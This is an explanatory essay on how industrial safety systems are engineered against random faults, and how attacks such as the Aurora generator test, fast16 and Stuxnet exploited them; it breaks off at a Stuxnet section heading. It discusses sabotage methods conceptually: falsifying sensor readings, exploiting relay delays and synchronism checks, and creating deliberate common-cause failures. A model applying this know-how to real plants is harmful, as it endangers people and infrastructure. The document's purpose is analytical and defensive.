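# Cyberattacks on industrial safety systems, from Stuxnet to Triton and after

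## How industrial safety systems are designed against random faults

Industrial safety systems shut down a machine, a chemical plant or part of a power grid when conditions become dangerous. They are separate from the equipment that runs the process day to day, and many sit idle for months or years until they are needed. Engineers design and certify them on the assumption that faults arise by chance, such as a drifting sensor, a stuck valve or a burnt-out circuit board. Since the 2000s attackers have spoofed, disabled or reprogrammed such systems, and we can understand what they achieved only if we know how engineers had judged the systems safe.

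### The layers around a reactor vessel

In some chemical plants, reactions inside steel vessels give off gas. If feed enters a vessel too fast or gas leaves too slowly, the pressure rises, and beyond some limit the vessel can rupture and release its contents. Plants use several barriers to keep an ordinary disturbance from causing a rupture.

The everyday barrier is normal control. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a valve to bring the pressure closer to that target. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and pumps. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, staff can follow the process and change targets and settings on an operator screen (HMI, for human-machine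 interface). People in the control room therefore know the vessel's condition mostly from the controllers' data. Engineers program the controller from another computer, the engineering workstation, and the controller runs whatever program the workstation last sent it.

If normal control fails and the pressure passes a first threshold, an alarm sounds. Someone then has to notice it, work out what is wrong and act in time, and the rules allow designers to assume only a modest reduction in risk from that response. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Chambers (2020) assumes at least a one-in-ten chance of failure for an alarm that runs on ordinary control equipment.

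At a higher pressure, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts without human intervention. An SIS consists of sensors, a controller and valves or switches, all separate from normal control, that bring the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. On the reactor, it might cut off the feed and open a vent. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip and an occasion when the plant needs the SIS a demand. Teaching slides from Purdue University show the normal control system and the SIS side by side on the same process, each with its own transmitter, controller and valve.

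The duplication is expensive, but it keeps one fault from removing both control and protection. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit whose overfill protection depended on the normal control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed too, causing a spill and the risk of a major explosion. According to NIST, an SIS was historically a stand-alone system with no connection to the rest of the plant, but some modern designs exchange data with the normal control system or combine control and protection in a single product.

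The last barrier is a mechanical relief valve. A spring holds it shut until the pressure forces it open, so it needs no sensor, program or network. It can still fail, and *Reliability Under Pressure* (2018), a conference paper on relief systems, warns that a plant can rely on a relief valve only if it has taken care over the valve's design, installation and maintenance.

### Protective relays

A short circuit can wreck a transformer or generator long before a person could respond, so utilities install protective relays, which detect electrical faults and open circuit breakers to isolate the damage. A relay can do this without instructions from the control centre, but it depends on other equipment. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, defines a protection system in its *MIDAS In-Depth Training* (2021) to include the relays, the instruments that supply them with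 voltage and current readings, the communications they need, the station batteries, and the wiring as far as the breaker's trip coil.

A relay has to trip when a fault occurs in its own zone and not trip otherwise. Relay engineers call the first property dependability and the second security, which here does not mean protection against intruders. The manufacturer SEL (2007) points out that no design can maximise both. A more sensitive relay misses fewer faults but disconnects more healthy lines. In practice the balance favours tripping. Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of error in *NERC MISOPS*, a US study of relay performance. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), which covers the western grid, found that 4.55% of operations in 2024 were wrong, the lowest share in five years.

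The reactor's designers face the same choice, since a needless trip stops production and requires another start-up, which carries its own risks. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, analyses a vessel much like the one above and expects operator error during start-up to overfill it twice as often as control loop failure would.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the requirements an SIS must meet. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in every industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries, and covers an SIS from specification and design through to operation and maintenance (IEC, 2016).

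The central quantity in both is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a protective system fails when needed. It depends mainly on dangerous undetected failures, which are faults that would prevent a trip and give no sign of themselves. If a pressure sensor freezes at a normal reading, for example, the plant keeps running and nobody knows that the protection is gone. Staff find such faults by proof testing, in which they exercise the system at fixed intervals to see whether it still works.

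Suppose that dangerous undetected failures arise at a rate λ per hour and that staff test every T hours. The chance of a failure within one interval is about λ × T. A failure is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it lies hidden for half of it, and the protection is out of action for this fraction of the time:

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same formula, but restricts it to systems with no more than one demand a year and no more than two per proof test, and assumes quick repairs. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, course material by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adds that the name "probability of failure on demand" (PFD) is slightly misleading, because a PFD is the share of time for which the function is down and does not depend on the demands themselves.

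The standards sort PFDs into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL), each a factor of ten apart.

| SIL | Average PFD | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Better sensors and more frequent tests lower the PFD only in proportion to the improvement. Redundancy lowers it much further. In two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), three channels measure or compute the same thing and the majority decides whether to trip. A single faulty channel can therefore neither block a needed trip nor cause a false one. The arrangement fails dangerously only when two channels are down at the same time.

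The formula for that case follows from the same reasoning. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show that within a test interval the first hidden failure lasts T/2 on average and the second T/3. Any of the three channels can fail first and either of the other two second, giving six sequences, so the formula is 6 × λ² × T/2 × T/3, or (λ × T)². Voting is attractive because λ × T is small, which makes its square much smaller.

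The square holds only if the channels fail independently, and they never quite do. One technician may miscalibrate all three sensors in an afternoon, or one manufacturing flaw may run through the whole batch. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause that disables several redundant channels together. They allow for it with the beta factor, β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. Voting is no help against that fraction, which behaves like a single channel with a failure rate of β × λ. For three voting channels the two parts add up:

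PFD ≈ ((1 − β) × λ × T)² + β × λ × T / 2

### The reactor's trip, worked through

Suppose each pressure channel has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour), and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A single channel then has a PFD of about 4.4 × 10⁻³. It would fail on about one demand in 230, which puts it in the SIL 2 band.

Three such channels with two-out-of-three voting and a β of 5% are less likely to fail on demand. Independent failures contribute about 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ and common-cause failures about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in some 3,500 demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. Common-cause failures account for three-quarters of the remaining risk, so a fourth or fifth channel would reduce it very little.

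To get from a PFD to a frequency of accidents, engineers multiply through the layers. The usual procedure is layer of protection analysis, which a group of chemical companies developed in the 1990s and which AIChE's *LOPA*, a short guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes as working in order-of-magnitude estimates. Take a control failure that sends the reactor's pressure up 0.1 times a year. The figure is conventional: Chambers explains that IEC 61511 lets nobody claim that ordinary control equipment fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is a little under 0.1 a year. The alarm fails one time in ten and the trip fails with a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴:

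0.1 × 0.1 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year

That is about once in 350,000 years. This figure does not count the protection from the relief valve. If the valve's designers can show that it is large enough and that nothing will clog it, including it at Beedle's figure of one failure in a hundred would lower the result a hundredfold. According to Beedle, companies typically set targets between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year for a single hazardous event.

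The result is sensitive to β, and 5% may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures by cause. They proposed a β of 15% for pressure, level, temperature and flow transmitters, compared with 6% in the standard Norwegian data handbook.

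| Protection | PFD | SIL band | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three voting channels, β = 0 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three voting channels, β = 5% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three voting channels, β = 15% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A real trip also needs a controller and valves, which add to its PFD. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), from an industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, gives a total PFD of 1.29 × 10⁻³ for an overpressure trip with three voting transmitters, a redundant controller and two shut-off valves, either of which is enough. The valves account for about four-fifths of the total and the transmitters for most of the rest. By this calculation, the controller, the computer at the centre of the SIS, needs the least attention. It contributes only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 0.15%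 of the total, because its self-diagnostics should catch more than 99% of the processor's dangerous faults.

### The assumptions behind the figure

An accident every 350,000 years is not something that anyone can observe. The figure rests on four assumptions:

- Failures do not seek out the moment of demand.
- Channels fail mostly independently of one another.
- Past failure rates predict future ones.
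- Tests and self-diagnostics reveal faults.

Together, these assumptions make up the random-fault model, in which failures occur by chance, at measurable rates, and at times unrelated to when they would do the most harm.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives a valid accident rate only if pressure surges and trip failures are independent. For worn hardware this is usually a fair assumption, since a frozen sensor can't cause a surge. But an intruder can disable the trip and then raise the pressure, which makes the two happen together and the calculation invalid.

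Independence is harder to achieve, even without an intruder, and it has to hold between layers as well as between channels. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand counts a layer as independent only if it demonstrably has no potential for a common-cause failure with any other layer the plant relies on. The reactor's alarm may well fail that test. If it takes its reading from the same control loop whose failure started the incident, it fails along with the loop, and Beedle gives it no credit. The accident frequency then rises tenfold, to one in about 35,000 years. ABB's *Beyond LOPA* describes a safety study of a batch reactor that made unjustified claims of independence, implying protection well beyond SIL 4. A regulatory inspector noticed the error.

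Engineers disagree about whether the usual assumptions about common-cause failures are too optimistic or too cautious. Hauge and colleagues found common-cause shares of 11% to 20% across the main types of equipment, against the customary 5% to 7%, and concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. The shares also differed a good deal between installations, so no single β suits every plant. Beedle worries that cautious rules lead companies to pay for protection they do not need. Under a strict reading, two control loops in the same computer count as dependent, yet if they run through separate input and output cards, a fault is extremely unlikely to disable exactly those two and leave the rest of the plant running. This argument is persuasive for accidental faults because they are not aimed at particular loops.

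Failure rates come from databases of past experience, and the models treat them as constant. Microchip's *Rationale*, part of a chip maker's safety documentation, explicitly assumes that failures occur at constant rates, proof tests are perfect, and redundant channels have no common cause of failure. Operating experience can provide a check on the rates. Beedle observes that a complex with 200 control loops, each failing dangerously 0.1 times a year, would have such a failure every couple of weeks, which seems too frequent for a working plant. The conventional rate for control loops is therefore probably pessimistic. This check is possible only because control loops fail often enough for their failures to be counted.

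The assumption about tests may be the weakest of the four for ordinary faults. A test that closes a valve and times the closure will not reveal whether the closed valve leaks. In the 61508 Association's example, a test without a leak check finds 85% of a valve's dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until someone overhauls the valve. Allowing for such imperfect tests lowers the trip's calculated risk reduction factor from 717 to 295. A badly done test can also do harm. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that certain high-level switches on fuel tanks work properly only if staff install and test them correctly.

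### Faults that the calculation leaves out

Safety engineers recognize that some failures are not random. IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and quantifies only the random ones. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, quotes the definitions in a mailing-list post, *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018). A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a component has degraded. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the software or the maintenance procedure, and it recurs until someone removes that cause. All failures other than random hardware failures count as systematic, including every failure caused by a software bug.

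The standard leaves systematic failures out of the PFD on the grounds that nobody can predict the events that lead to them well enough to give them a rate. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, from the safety certification firm exida, the committee decided to count only random failures because it believed engineers could permanently fix a design or procedural fault once they had found it.

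The standard treats systematic faults differently, through working methods that make mistakes less likely and easier to catch. IEC's *Overview of techniques and measures* (2010) has one annex on controlling random hardware failures and another on avoiding systematic ones. The draft standard already had separate provisions for random, common-cause and systematic faults, as Brazendale (1995) described in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*. A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The catalogue entry in Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* says that the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that the equipment has achieved. It also adds requirements on the competence of staff and the independence of those who check their work.

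The record suggests that these faults deserve at least as much attention as worn parts. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre traced how the layers of protection had failed. The tank's gauge stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks. The tank's alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so they were useless. The high-level switch should have worked even with the gauge stuck, but it was in the wrong position, and the company that installed and maintained it had not understood how it operated. A failure rate for the switch's components would not have accounted for either problem.

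Relays show the same pattern in larger numbers. WECC recorded 54 wrong operations in the western grid in the third quarter of 2024. Incorrect settings caused 22 of them, and relays that had failed or malfunctioned caused nine. In the 22 cases, the relays worked as configured, but someone had entered the wrong settings.

The standard divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and sabotage belongs to the second group. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) therefore does not account for it, and protection has to come from the security clauses that now accompany the reliability rules.

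## The 2007 Aurora generator test

In March 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker from a laptop. The test, known as Aurora, was part of a Department of Homeland Security programme on control systems. According to Joe Weiss, an engineer who later worked on countermeasures, government laboratories had staged break-ins to such systems for some years, but industry executives had not taken them seriously. Weiss writes in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that the organisers of Aurora wanted to show that an intruder could break machinery using equipment already on site, including protective equipment.

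### What the laboratory did

According to Waltman's *Aurora*, the generator weighed 27 tons, the preparations took almost a year and the project cost more than two million dollars. The test lasted three minutes. The generator was small by grid standards, with an output of 2.25 megawatts according to Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack* (2025).

The researchers opened a breaker between the generator and the grid, let the two drift out of step, and closed it again. According to Zeller's description of the video in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (2011), they did this more than a dozen times. The machine jolted, small pieces flew off the coupling between the engine and generator, and white smoke from the coupling filled the room. Instruments reportedly recorded torques up to five times normal. The engine was beyond repair and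 was scrapped. Weiss, in Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), reports damage to 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and to the coupling.

The government told industry about Aurora before it told the public. A document index in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013) lists a memo calling the chief nuclear officers of power reactors to a special meeting on 13 June 2007. That September, the Associated Press obtained the video of the test, which was marked "Official Use Only". The agency's report, quoted in Schneier's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct* (2007), wrongly described a turbine spinning wildly out of control. A diesel engine drove the generator, and repeated jolts broke it.

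CNN also broadcast the footage, and its report (Meserve, 2007) included an economist's estimate that a three-month blackout across a third of the country would cost $700 billion. The test provided no evidence about a blackout of that size. The researchers had destroyed one small generator, and monitoring of the surrounding grid showed no noticeable effect.

The Department of Homeland Security released most of the official papers on the Aurora test by mistake. In *Operation Aurora*, Ainslie (2014) asked the department for records on an unrelated hacking campaign of the same name, which Google had disclosed in 2010. The department instead sent 840 pages on the generator project. SecurityWeek reported that many of them were old weekly reports from the control systems programme.

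### Why closing a breaker out of step does damage

Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, so the voltages of a generator and the grid both rise and fall in regular waves. Before the generator connects to the grid, the two waves must have the same height and frequency, and their peaks must coincide.

The position of the generator's rotor determines where its voltage wave is in the cycle. While the breaker is closed, the grid keeps the rotor in step. When the breaker opens, the engine keeps driving the rotor but the grid no longer draws power from the generator, so the rotor speeds up and its wave moves ahead of the grid's. If the breaker then closes, the far more powerful grid wrenches the rotor back towards its proper position. A large current surges through the windings, and the torque twists the shaft between the engine and the rotor.

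Engineers measure the gap between the waves as an angle, δ. At zero degrees the waves coincide, and at 180 degrees one is at its positive peak when the other is at its negative peak. For two sources of equal voltage V, the surge is roughly

I ≈ 2 × V × sin(δ/2) / X

where X is the combined resistance to sudden current of the generator, its transformer and the grid (engineers call it reactance). The formula comes from Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, who analysed an accident at a Canadian hydroelectric plant. On a scale where the machine's rated voltage and current both equal 1, X at that plant was about 0.375. A closing at 180 degrees should therefore produce about 5.3 times the rated current, and the recorded figure was about five. A stronger grid has a lower X and makes the surge worse.

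*Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, explains that shafts lose some of their life with every severe event. There is therefore no single torque at which a shaft breaks. Manufacturers design generators to survive a short circuit at their own terminals, but a bad closing can be even more severe. According to the standard EPRI quotes, the worst cases may require a rebuilt stator or a new rotor.

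### How protection became the means of damage

To avoid needless trips, a generator's relays have to ignore wandering grid frequency, large loads switching on and off, and stray measurement errors. They therefore smooth their readings over several samples, and engineers add a delay before the trip. Zeller (2010) explains in *Myth or Reality* that the attack exploits this lag by opening the breaker, letting the generator drift and closing the breaker again before the relays respond.

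Engineers can tighten the relays only so far, because generators must stay connected through disturbances to support the grid. EPRI found that frequency protection with typical settings would respond too slowly, and that a US reliability standard limits how sensitive engineers can make it. Overcurrent protection acts too late to prevent the shock to the shaft, because the current becomes excessive only once the breaker has closed.

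The compromise is sensible for ordinary faults. Lightning and broken insulation occur independently of a relay's delay, and they do not recur a dozen times in a row, each time stopping just before the relay trips. An attacker, however, can find out what the protection tolerates and stay within it. This completely invalidates the reliability calculation's assumption that failures are not timed for the worst moment.

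The breaker matters as much as the delay. It isolates faults and restores the connection once they have cleared. Modern relays control it, and many accept commands over a communications link so that staff need not travel to the site. Anyone who controls such a relay can open and close the breaker at will. In the Idaho test, the breaker meant to protect the generator repeatedly reconnected it to the grid out of sync, and the grid's power jolted the machine each time.

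### The dispute over the setup

Zeller works for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), the relay maker, and doubts that the setup was representative. He says it lacked three protections: switches that stop the machine when it vibrates too much, a limit on the engine's speed, and a synchronism check on the breaker joining the generator to the grid. A synchronism check compares the voltages on the two sides of a breaker and blocks closing unless they are in step. According to Zeller, the relay had this function, but the testers disabled it as part of the simulated attack. He adds that they treated gaining access as trivial, although a real intruder would have had to learn the site's electrical layout, get past passwords and avoid setting off an access alarm.

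Weiss rejects this. In a reply in Control Global, a trade magazine, he wrote that independent consultants had configured the protection to industry standards and that industry observers had reviewed it. He said everything normally found on such a generator was on, including synchronism-check relays and vibration sensors. He and three co-authors repeated in Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* that the testers had not disabled any synchronism check. In 2020 he cited the test's designer, who said nobody had hacked the relays or bypassed their protection.

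Other accounts are closer to Zeller's. A technical paper from GE Digital Energy, another relay maker, refers to a demonstration that depended on hacking and disabling the synchronism check. Kevin Perry, a retired auditor of grid security, says in a footnote to the Energy Central article that the attack changed the relay's settings to allow a damaging connection. The manufacturer Basler Electric describes Aurora in general as an attack that takes control of both the breaker and the synchronism check.

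The breaker repeatedly closed badly out of step. A synchronism check on that breaker would have blocked each attempt if it had been switched on, set normally and applied to every closing command. So the check there was absent, disabled, loosely set or not applied to the commands the researchers used. Weiss may still be right that a check was running elsewhere. If someone opens a breaker further along the line, the check on the generator's own breaker detects no difference because its two sides are still joined, as Zeller himself points out. That would reconcile much of the testimony, but not the flat contradiction over whether the testers switched anything off. Weiss's wording also varies. In 2020 he wrote that the test used "the appropriate relay settings", and in 2025 that it used existing ones.

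Both men have a stake in the matter. Zeller's employer, SEL, sells relays and may have made the one used in the test. Weiss belonged to a Defense Department team that promoted extra hardware to prevent such attacks, although SEL makes one of the two devices available.

If the synchronism check was disabled, that would not invalidate the test, because an intruder who can change a relay's settings can also switch off its functions. The missing vibration and speed protection, if Zeller is right about it, is a more serious objection, because either might have stopped the machine after the first few jolts. The test supports the conclusion that someone who controls the right relay can use it to destroy a generator, but it is poor evidence of how easily an outsider could get that control. The two sides are closer on the main engineering point than their tone suggests, since Zeller also writes that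 standard generator protection is not enough to stop a well-executed attack.

### An accident at BC Hydro

Better evidence on that point comes from BC Hydro, the public utility in British Columbia, where staff twice connected a large hydroelectric generator to the grid 180 degrees out of phase in December 2021. No attacker was involved. Nagpal and colleagues, two of whom work for SEL, reconstructed what happened.

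The crew was recommissioning the generator after replacing its transformer and modernising its control panels. During the work, an installer had wired a small voltage transformer backwards, following a drawing that showed its terminals in the wrong arrangement. This smaller transformer supplied the grid's voltage signal to the automatic synchroniser, the dial that staff watch when they close a breaker by hand, and the synchronism-check relay. All three therefore indicated a perfect match when the generator and the grid were 180 degrees out of phase.

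A test should have exposed the mistake, but the worker who carried it out missed the measurement on the affected side of the transformer. Someone then prepared the official report from the previous unit's report, which already had perfect values for that measurement, and the reviewers approved it.

On 3 December the crew closed the breaker with the automatic synchroniser. Another generator at the plant tripped at once, and investigators focused on that machine and found a real error in its governor's configuration. The newly connected generator had neither tripped nor raised an unusual alarm. The crew suspected that the synchroniser had closed the breaker at a poor phase angle, perhaps because the breaker's closing time had drifted, but they did not consider that the two sides might have been 180 degrees out of phase.

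Four days later the crew closed the breaker by hand, hoping for a gentler connection. The operator followed the dial correctly, but this connected the two sides exactly 180 degrees out of phase. The current peaked at 232,000 amperes, and the grid drove the generator as a motor for a few seconds. Several protective functions began to respond, but none tripped. The crew went on to run a 30-hour test of the transformer and became suspicious only afterwards, because such a careful closing should have caused hardly any disturbance.

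The case shows how much depends on the synchronism check. Once the wiring error had defeated it, the generator's ordinary protection did nothing, as Weiss and Zeller would both have expected. This was a textbook common-cause failure, in which three devices were no better than one because they shared an input. BC Hydro had used dedicated protection against out-of-step closing for at least 20 years on the breaker that normally connected the generator. The breaker used in these tests had none because engineers feared that the protection would trip needlessly there.

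Later inspections found no damage, but nobody could say how much the two events had shortened the generator's life. The torque had reached nearly four times the rated value, compared with 2.3 times during a line fault caused by lightning in 2018. The generator's survival is consistent with the Idaho result, because the machines were very different and BC Hydro's took two blows instead of more than a dozen. Such damage accumulates, and an attacker would have no reason to stop after the second closing.

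### Countermeasures and how widely utilities adopted them

The most direct countermeasure is a synchronism check on every breaker that can separate the generator from the grid, applied to all closing commands, including those from manual switches. Zeller also recommends a delay before any breaker can close again, which gives the other protection time to act and costs very little. Because these measures help only while the attacker cannot change them, he further proposes a second relay, with no communications link and in a separately secured location, that would have to approve what the main relay does. This design allows for the possibility that an attacker may already control the main relay, whereas a spare only guards against breakdown.

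Another approach is to detect that the generator has separated from the grid and disconnect it before the breaker closes again. Detection usually relies on a sudden change in frequency or voltage. But if the generator is supplying as much power as the local load consumes, these barely change when the grid connection opens, and EPRI notes that the separation may go undetected. EPRI regards physical and computer security as the first line of defence, which none of these protective functions can replace.

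Two manufacturers built such detection into dedicated devices. Weiss and his co-authors estimated that each cost less than a few thousand dollars and that a small utility with 20 substations would need between 10 and 80. Objections have focused more on needless trips than on price. According to Control Global's *Latest Aurora information*, a study for the utility Dominion concluded that the devices significantly compromised security, which to relay engineers means a relay's ability to avoid tripping needlessly. Zeller makes a similar point, that any additional device able to shut down a generator can do so by mistake. The tolerance that lets the attack through exists to prevent those mistakes, so some added risk of needless trips is hard to avoid.

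NERC issued a first advisory in the summer of 2007 and a formal recommendation in October 2010. The recommendation required nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners to report their progress every six months until they had finished, but failure to carry it out was not in itself grounds for enforcement. An article in Power Magazine argues that the first advisory even discouraged protection, because it brought more equipment under security rules and audits. In 2013 the article reported only two utilities known to be installing the special hardware. That figure excludes utilities that relied on synchronism checks, closing delays or better passwords, so it understates the response by an unknown amount.

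Opinion remains divided. In 2025 Weiss called Aurora an existential threat to infrastructure and said the industry still showed little interest in it. He pointed to a 2016 demonstration in which a security company's team, unfamiliar with relays, took over a modern one and removed its ability to trip. His examples of damage in the field are weaker evidence. A reclosing on the local utility's side damaged cooling motors at a US data centre, but nobody could establish whether it was deliberate, or even whether the utility was responsible. A turbine failure in Iran resembled the generator failure in the Idaho test, which is the main reason for suspecting an attack.

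The Energy Central article, from the same year, takes the opposite view. It considers a purely remote attack unlikely to succeed now that utilities have stronger security, partly because of the publicity around the test, and argues that the grid has enough redundancy to withstand the loss of even two or three generators. This is a good answer to fears of a national blackout, but it is less reassuring for the owner of the machine, because replacing large electrical equipment can take nine to eighteen months by Control Global's estimate, and the same kind of closing can damage motors in refineries, water systems and pipeline stations.

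## Stuxnet and the falsified centrifuge readings

In August 2005, a year and a half before the Aurora test, someone compiled a program that made engineering simulations produce wrong results. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, first described the program publicly in April 2026. Like Stuxnet, the software built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, fast16 gave engineers false data about a physical process, but it did not attack machinery.

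### fast16

Fast16 altered other programs as the computer read them from disk, leaving the files intact. SentinelLABS narrowed the likely targets to three simulation packages. One was LS-DYNA, which engineers use to model car crashes and which Iran had used in research on explosives. A few weeks later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. Fast16 tampered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, which weapons designers run to learn whether a device would reach a nuclear chain reaction. It left the early part of each run unchanged. Past a certain degree of compression, it reported less pressure than the simulation had calculated, and the gap widened as compression increased.

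Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis written before the target was known, found that the false curve followed a fixed formula and, once the tampering had started, was unaffected by later events in the simulation. Reversemode guessed that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was, so that it would fail in use, but Symantec's findings point to a different purpose.

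An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation on another machine. Fast16 undermined this check by copying itself to other computers on the same network, so a second computer was likely to give the same wrong answer. The attackers had deliberately created a common-cause failure. Fast16 did not spread beyond the local network or to machines that ran any of 18 security products, so a computer it had not infected could still have exposed the error.

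It is unclear how often any of this happened. Researchers have a single copy of fast16, which someone uploaded to a malware-scanning site in 2017, and no account from a victim. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that nobody knows when the attackers released it. Symantec found that the code was adapted to as many as ten versions of the simulation programs, and the developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. This is the best sign of real use, though Symantec calls it anecdotal. Engineers with baffling results may have gone back to the older software, and the developers may then have added support for it.

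Accounts also differ on what the engineers would have seen. In Zetter's article, Symantec's researchers say that the false pressures would have made a working design look like a failure. The physicist David Albright adds that this would have wasted the engineers' time and hurt their morale, but he doubts that wrong figures ever reached a real device. Symantec's own report is less definite, allowing for a false failure, a false success or merely strange numbers. It notes that an expert might have seen that the altered values were inconsistent with the rest.

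It is also unknown who wrote fast16. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. One file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with an instruction to carry on if they found fast16. This suggests that the NSA knew of fast16 and did not want its operators to interfere with it, but does not prove that the NSA wrote it. SentinelLABS attributes it only to a well-resourced government programme. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it "probably US in origin", and Zetter names the United States, Israel or another ally.

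Albright considers Iran the likely target but does not exclude North Korea or Syria. One difficulty is that US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, before this copy of fast16 was compiled. Albright believes a reduced programme continued, mainly on computers, which would have made simulations an attractive target.

SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, which is right only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010. Stuxnet's developers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005, so Zetter treats the two programs as contemporaries and possibly as parts of one campaign.

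### Protecting centrifuges that often broke

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall rotor about a thousand times a second. The heavier uranium moves towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in the lighter uranium that reactors and weapons need. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 groups, or stages, until 2012. Gas entered at one stage, and the enriched and depleted streams left at opposite ends of the cascade.

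Ralph Langner, a German control system specialist, spent three years analysing Stuxnet and the plant it targeted. He describes Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, as an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on. Iran never got it to run reliably but could build new machines faster than the old ones broke. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, who said that as many as 10% could fail in a year. At that rate, a single cascade would lose about 16 machines a year, or one every three weeks.

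*Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, explains that a crashing centrifuge rotor turns its energy into heat and sends a pulse of hot gas down the pipes, which can wreck other centrifuges. Each centrifuge at Natanz therefore had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. If the vibration passed a limit, the valves closed within milliseconds and isolated the machine. The rest of the cascade kept running, and staff replaced the broken centrifuge later.

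When several centrifuges in one stage were isolated, gas built up in the others. Centrifuges work close to a vacuum and tolerate very little extra pressure. A modest rise lowers their output, a larger one strains the rotors, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid. To prevent this, Iran's engineers fitted an exhaust valve to every stage. If a sensor measured too much pressure, a small dedicated controller opened the valve and released gas into the dump system, a set of pipes and tanks that other enrichment plants keep for emergencies.

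These valves, sensors and controllers made up the cascade protection system. Unlike the reactor's trip, it was meant to keep production going while parts of the plant failed. Langner argues that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without it. Failed centrifuges were so common that they appear as grey dots on control room screens in official press photographs from 2008.

This was a good design for random faults, but it had two weaknesses against an intruder. A single programmable logic controller handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, so anyone who changed its program could affect all of them. Centrifuges also broke so often in normal operation that additional failures would not look suspicious at first.

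### The earlier version: closing the valves

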